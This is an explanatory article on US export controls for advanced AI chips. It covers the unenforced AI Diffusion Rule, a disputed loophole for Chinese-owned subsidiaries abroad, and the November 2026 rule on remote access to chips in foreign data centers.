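Since November 17, 2023, companies headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, had needed a license for advanced chips wherever they took delivery. BIS put this requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with particular users and uses. The requirement applied to both the most powerful chips, marked ".a" in the regulations, and a less powerful class marked ".b".

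The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for ".a" chips made a separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries redundant, so the drafters moved the older requirement for these chips into section 742.6 as part of the new control. They left the test for ".b" chips where it was. This arrangement worked as long as BIS enforced the whole rule.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Suppose that a manufacturer wanted to sell servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The 2023 rules required a license because of the buyer's parent, and the AI Diffusion Rule required one for buyers worldwide. After May 2025, BIS had set the worldwide requirement aside, but the 2023 paragraph on parent companies no longer covered these chips. BIS could have restored the old wording by formally repealing the rule,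 but not through an order to enforcement staff. Hawkins reports that people widely understood the controls to continue for the 45 countries covered since 2023, but that BIS said nothing about the rest of the world.

Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the withdrawal was a rule that Congress had a right to review. On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet reviewable, because Commerce had taken none of the formal steps toward it. But the order not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone, so Commerce should have submitted the order to Congress before it took effect.

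Commerce had argued that the announcement only told the public how it meant to use its discretion. It had not sent the announcement to Congress, and GAO could not force it to. The law firm Pillsbury nevertheless advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the unenforced rule, because the government has five years to bring an export control case. A shipment made in June 2025 could therefore lead to a case in 2030, under another president.

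### The memo and the guidance

On May 29, 2026, an unsigned memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. People familiar with it told Hawkins that its writers were outside the administration. The memo claimed that, in practice, American controls no longer stopped Chinese companies from getting the best AI chips. That was an exaggeration even if its legal reasoning was right, because the controls on shipments to China and the other 44 countries remained. Nvidia and AMD were also under separate restrictions on sales to Chinese customers anywhere. The possible gap was for companies that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers, though that is how most of the hardware is sold.

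BIS replied that Sunday in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), saying it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside the countries controlled before 2025. BIS reasoned that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered this requirement, because the requirement was older than the rule. A bureau official later told Hawkins that anyone who had shipped to these companies without a license had broken the law.

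Some evidence supports this position. The January 2026 rule had kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers abroad, which would have been pointless if they needed no license. Some companies had kept applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. Lawyers interviewed in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) also considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction.

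Yet a policy for reviewing applications does not determine whether a company must apply. The provision BIS cited in the guidance is in section 742.6, where the AI Diffusion Rule had put it, so BIS was claiming to have enforced part of a rule it had publicly told its staff not to enforce. Less than three weeks before the guidance, GAO, which had consulted Commerce, described the non-enforcement policy as a blanket one, with no exception for Chinese-owned buyers.

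Some Trump officials and export control specialists privately believed that the license requirement had not been in effect until Sunday, May 31, 2026. GAO's interpretation was that the requirement had remained law throughout, along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had not made clear whether it would act on a violation, and a company that relied on the May 2025 announcement would have had a reasonable defense. This uncertainty lasted a little over a year, from May 13, 2025, until that Sunday.

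The memo also alleged that in spring 2026 BIS had given a company a written opinion that no license was needed. It offered no evidence, and the BIS official called the claim false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said the bureau was reviewing its records.

### Did Chinese companies get the chips?

No public record shows that a Chinese-owned company in Southeast Asia bought Blackwell chips through this gap, and Hawkins found it unclear whether any did. Nvidia dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said its partners had always acted as if the loophole did not exist.

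The evidence for large sales is thin. A single chip industry source told the Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought that Chinese companies had bought them "very likely at scale". *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, cites a surge in orders from Southeast Asia. But American and local companies were building data centers there too, and the brief does not separate their orders from those of Chinese subsidiaries. It also cites a New York Times report that China's military had sought Nvidia chips before and after the controls began, which is evidence of demand but does not show that any chips came through this gap.

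One sentence in the BIS guidance does give the critics some support, because it let data center operators acting in good faith keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". BIS would have had little reason to add this unless it thought some operators might hold chips shipped without a license. FDD wanted the department to start taking such chips out of Chinese companies' reach and Congress to investigate how many there were. Senators Warren and Andy Kim criticized policies that they said might have accidentally let the chips through. Although by BIS's account there had never been a loophole, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, praised BIS for closing it.

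### Chips made for hidden customers

McGuire and the memo's writers had identified another possible gap involving factories, such as TSMC in Taiwan, that make chips to other companies' designs. The guidance did not directly address it. In 2023 and 2024, Huawei had obtained millions of processor dies from TSMC through a front company, Sophgo, according to the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026). In response, BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025. Under it, BIS presumes that an advanced chip made for a designer it has not approved belongs to the ".a" class, unless the factory can show otherwise.

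But the classification matters only if ".a" chips need a license, and for most countries that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, said that by not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, BIS had arguably nullified the other. The BIS official denied this and said the bureau was considering further guidance.

In a letter that his committee published on August 10, 2026, Moolenaar was still asking BIS to clarify whether the foundry rule applied. He wrote that many companies already seemed to assume it did, but that others could adopt the opposite reading or use it as a defense against enforcement. He suggested that BIS could either issue another guidance document or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate license requirement for chip factories.

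## The November 2026 rule that formally repealed it

Three months after Moolenaar's letter, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule as part of a regulation that deals mainly with Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. That regulation, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. Like the 2025 rule, it is an interim final rule, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI".

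### Renting instead of buying

According to BIS, a Chinese company in 2026 needed a license to buy Nvidia's best chips anywhere in the world, and BIS would normally refuse the license. Renting the chips was much easier. BIS had issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, an export happens when something controlled goes abroad, such as a chip or a copy of a program, and a customer who rents time on a server receives only the results of a computation.

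Wiley concludes that, before the new rule, US controls did not stop data centers from serving customers even if shipping the chips to them would have required a license. That is slightly too strong, given BIS's May 2025 policy statement on military and weapons uses, but ordinary commercial renting remained legal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such renting "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips.

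The AI Diffusion Rule took some limited steps to restrict cloud access (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), such as requiring a certificate from buyers in allied countries. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate in advance, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Congress tried to deal with the problem by statute. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. On January 12, 2026, the House passed a revised version that would give BIS explicit power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule does not depend on that bill. BIS attached a condition to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export, so a supplier may need a license because of what a data center will do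 with the chips.

### The control on data centers

A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, another D:5 country or Macau. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The requirement applies to data centers in any foreign country, including close allies such as Germany and Japan.

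Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 760 H100s would draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS told sellers in 2025 to look more closely at a data center. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would need more than ten years to complete the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. The new control will therefore apply to many customers whose clusters are far too small to train a leading model.

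BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from running advanced models on rented chips as well as training them, which goes further than its May 2025 policy statement. Under the new rule, a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Indonesia to run a chatbot for users there exceeds the threshold.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that "linked data centers" count together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten unconnected sites with 700 H100s each might still fall outside the control. They would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but they could run finished models well. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that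 serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The control also applies after the chips have arrived. For example, an operator in Thailand that bought 5,000 H100s for local customers in 2025 would need a license to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company in 2027. The change of use requires the license, even if no chip moves and the operator bought the chips second-hand. Companies also cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* exception, which exempts foreign products from the EAR if they contain only a little American content.

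Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Under this wording, operators seem to risk losing access to new chips more than being penalized for the chips they already have.

BIS will review applications case by case. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary that wants to buy the same chips faces a presumption of denial, so BIS might let a company rent chips that it would not let the company buy.

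The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or posts an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But a Chinese internet company could use the same chips to train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is using the chips for.

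The rule covers only chips that leave the United States or change use abroad, so it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the bill in Congress is meant to extend export controls to some foreign access to computing power inside the United States.

### Five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". These additions to the 45 countries controlled since 2023 bring the total to about 50. Buyers in India or Poland can import the chips without a license unless they have a Chinese parent company or plan to rent enough of the chips to Chinese companies to trigger the requirement.

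The secretary of commerce can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. This lets the government respond when smugglers move to a new country, but only after they have moved there. The AI Diffusion Rule did not have this weakness because it required licenses worldwide.

BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The consequences could include restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. These measures go well beyond chips, and a government could face them for the actions of private data centers on its territory.

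Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly, and the first cycle began on December 1, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter. An American cloud company can fill a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian, French or Japanese competitor has to apply for one. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies from the 18 allies could apply for the same universal status as American ones. The exemption does not extend to the control on data centers, so the American company would still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

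The rule also tightens the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025. If a chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a place to which exports of advanced chips require a license, the factory or packager now has fewer ways to overcome the presumption that the chip belongs to the most tightly controlled class. This partly addresses Moolenaar's complaint about hidden customers such as Huawei.

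### What BIS repealed and what it kept

BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, and with it the license exceptions for the 18 allies and for low-volume purchases. It also deleted the control on model weights, including weights that foreign companies produce on chips made with US technology. This was the first American export control on model weights, and it was never enforced. Gayed also lists the data center part of the validated end user program among the deletions, but mentions only its caps elsewhere in the same article.

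Two parts of the old rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the license exception for chips that pass through factories and warehouses on their way to market. The other is the worldwide reach of the provision that brings foreign-made chips under the EAR if they depend on US technology. BIS needs that reach for its new control because it would otherwise have a weaker claim over a chip that goes directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Ireland.

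BIS writes in the new rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", although the agency's May 2026 guidance relied on a paragraph from the AI Diffusion Rule.

| | AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Remote access rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | License required worldwide, with exceptions for 18 allies | License required for about 50 countries, and for data centers in any foreign country that serve Chinese and similar customers above the threshold |
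| Quantity limits | 790 million TPP per middle-group country for 2025–2027, with separate ceilings for validated end users | No country caps; license needed above 12 million TPP for customers from D:5 countries or Macau |
| US companies | At least half of their computing power at home and at most 7 percent in any one middle-group country, if they wanted universal status | Exempt from the requirement for the five added countries if exporters file reports |
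| Remote access | Limits on renting chips for training the most advanced models | License needed above the threshold for training or running models; recommender systems exempt |
| Model weights | License for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Control repealed |
| Security standards | Detailed standards for validated end users' buildings, networks and staff | Checks on customers and their owners; BIS can attach further conditions to individual licenses |

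### Was the replacement simpler?

The November 2026 rule ended national allocations for most countries, so they no longer constrain companies in Warsaw or Mumbai. It also stopped dividing the EU into two groups. These changes meet most of the diplomatic objections of 2025. The new rule fills 30 pages of the Federal Register, compared with 41 for the old one. Gayed calls it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy.

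Before 2025, a Malaysian university could import advanced chips freely. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. It now needs a license for the same purchase. Malaysia has avoided a cap on its total imports, but BIS can refuse individual applications, and buyers cannot look up in advance how many chips their country may have.

Several features of the old rule have come back in another form. The US government still groups countries by how much it trusts them, though the less trusted group is much smaller. American cloud companies have a larger advantage than before in markets where demand is growing fast, because BIS has dropped the limits on how much they may build abroad. License requirements still depend on a TPP threshold, but it now applies to what a data center provides to certain customers instead of what a country imports.

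Compliance has become harder for data center operators. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the heaviest duties fell on companies that chose to become validated end users, and much of the counting happened when chips were sold. Now an operator in any foreign country has to find out who ultimately owns its customers and how much computing power they use, for as long as it has the chips. It also has to ask whether customers are reselling computing time, because the control covers indirect access. A small provider in Spain that had never applied for an American license could break the rule if it misjudged a reseller after ignoring clear warning signs.

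Companies may not get much help with this. In *Mind the Gap*, which CSIS published ten days before the rule took effect, Powers (2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry, adding to the burden of compliance.

### Timing and reception

BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

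The rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain why the rule came out that week, but the government already wanted one. Officials had been drafting replacements for over a year, and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited".

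Moolenaar welcomed the rule the same day. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" and that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The second remark is true of Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not of the H200, which the administration had opened to case-by-case sales to China in January.

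Malaysia has the most to lose among the five countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply, but he also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data center services for third parties, The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it had official word of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Singapore, which said less in public, was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets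 AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

On December 1 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that he would accept American conditions on American companies but not on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Under the condition he described, chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States. He seems to have had wider trade negotiations in mind, since the five-country requirement concerns chips entering Malaysia. That requirement also reverses his proposal by exempting American companies and requiring everybody else to get a license.

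The law firm Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that Chinese companies could access remotely. An operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2024 could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in its defense. But the five-year period for bringing a case has not run out, and an operator that applies for a license to continue the service will have to tell BIS about it. The firm advises companies to consider raising their concerns before the comment period closes.
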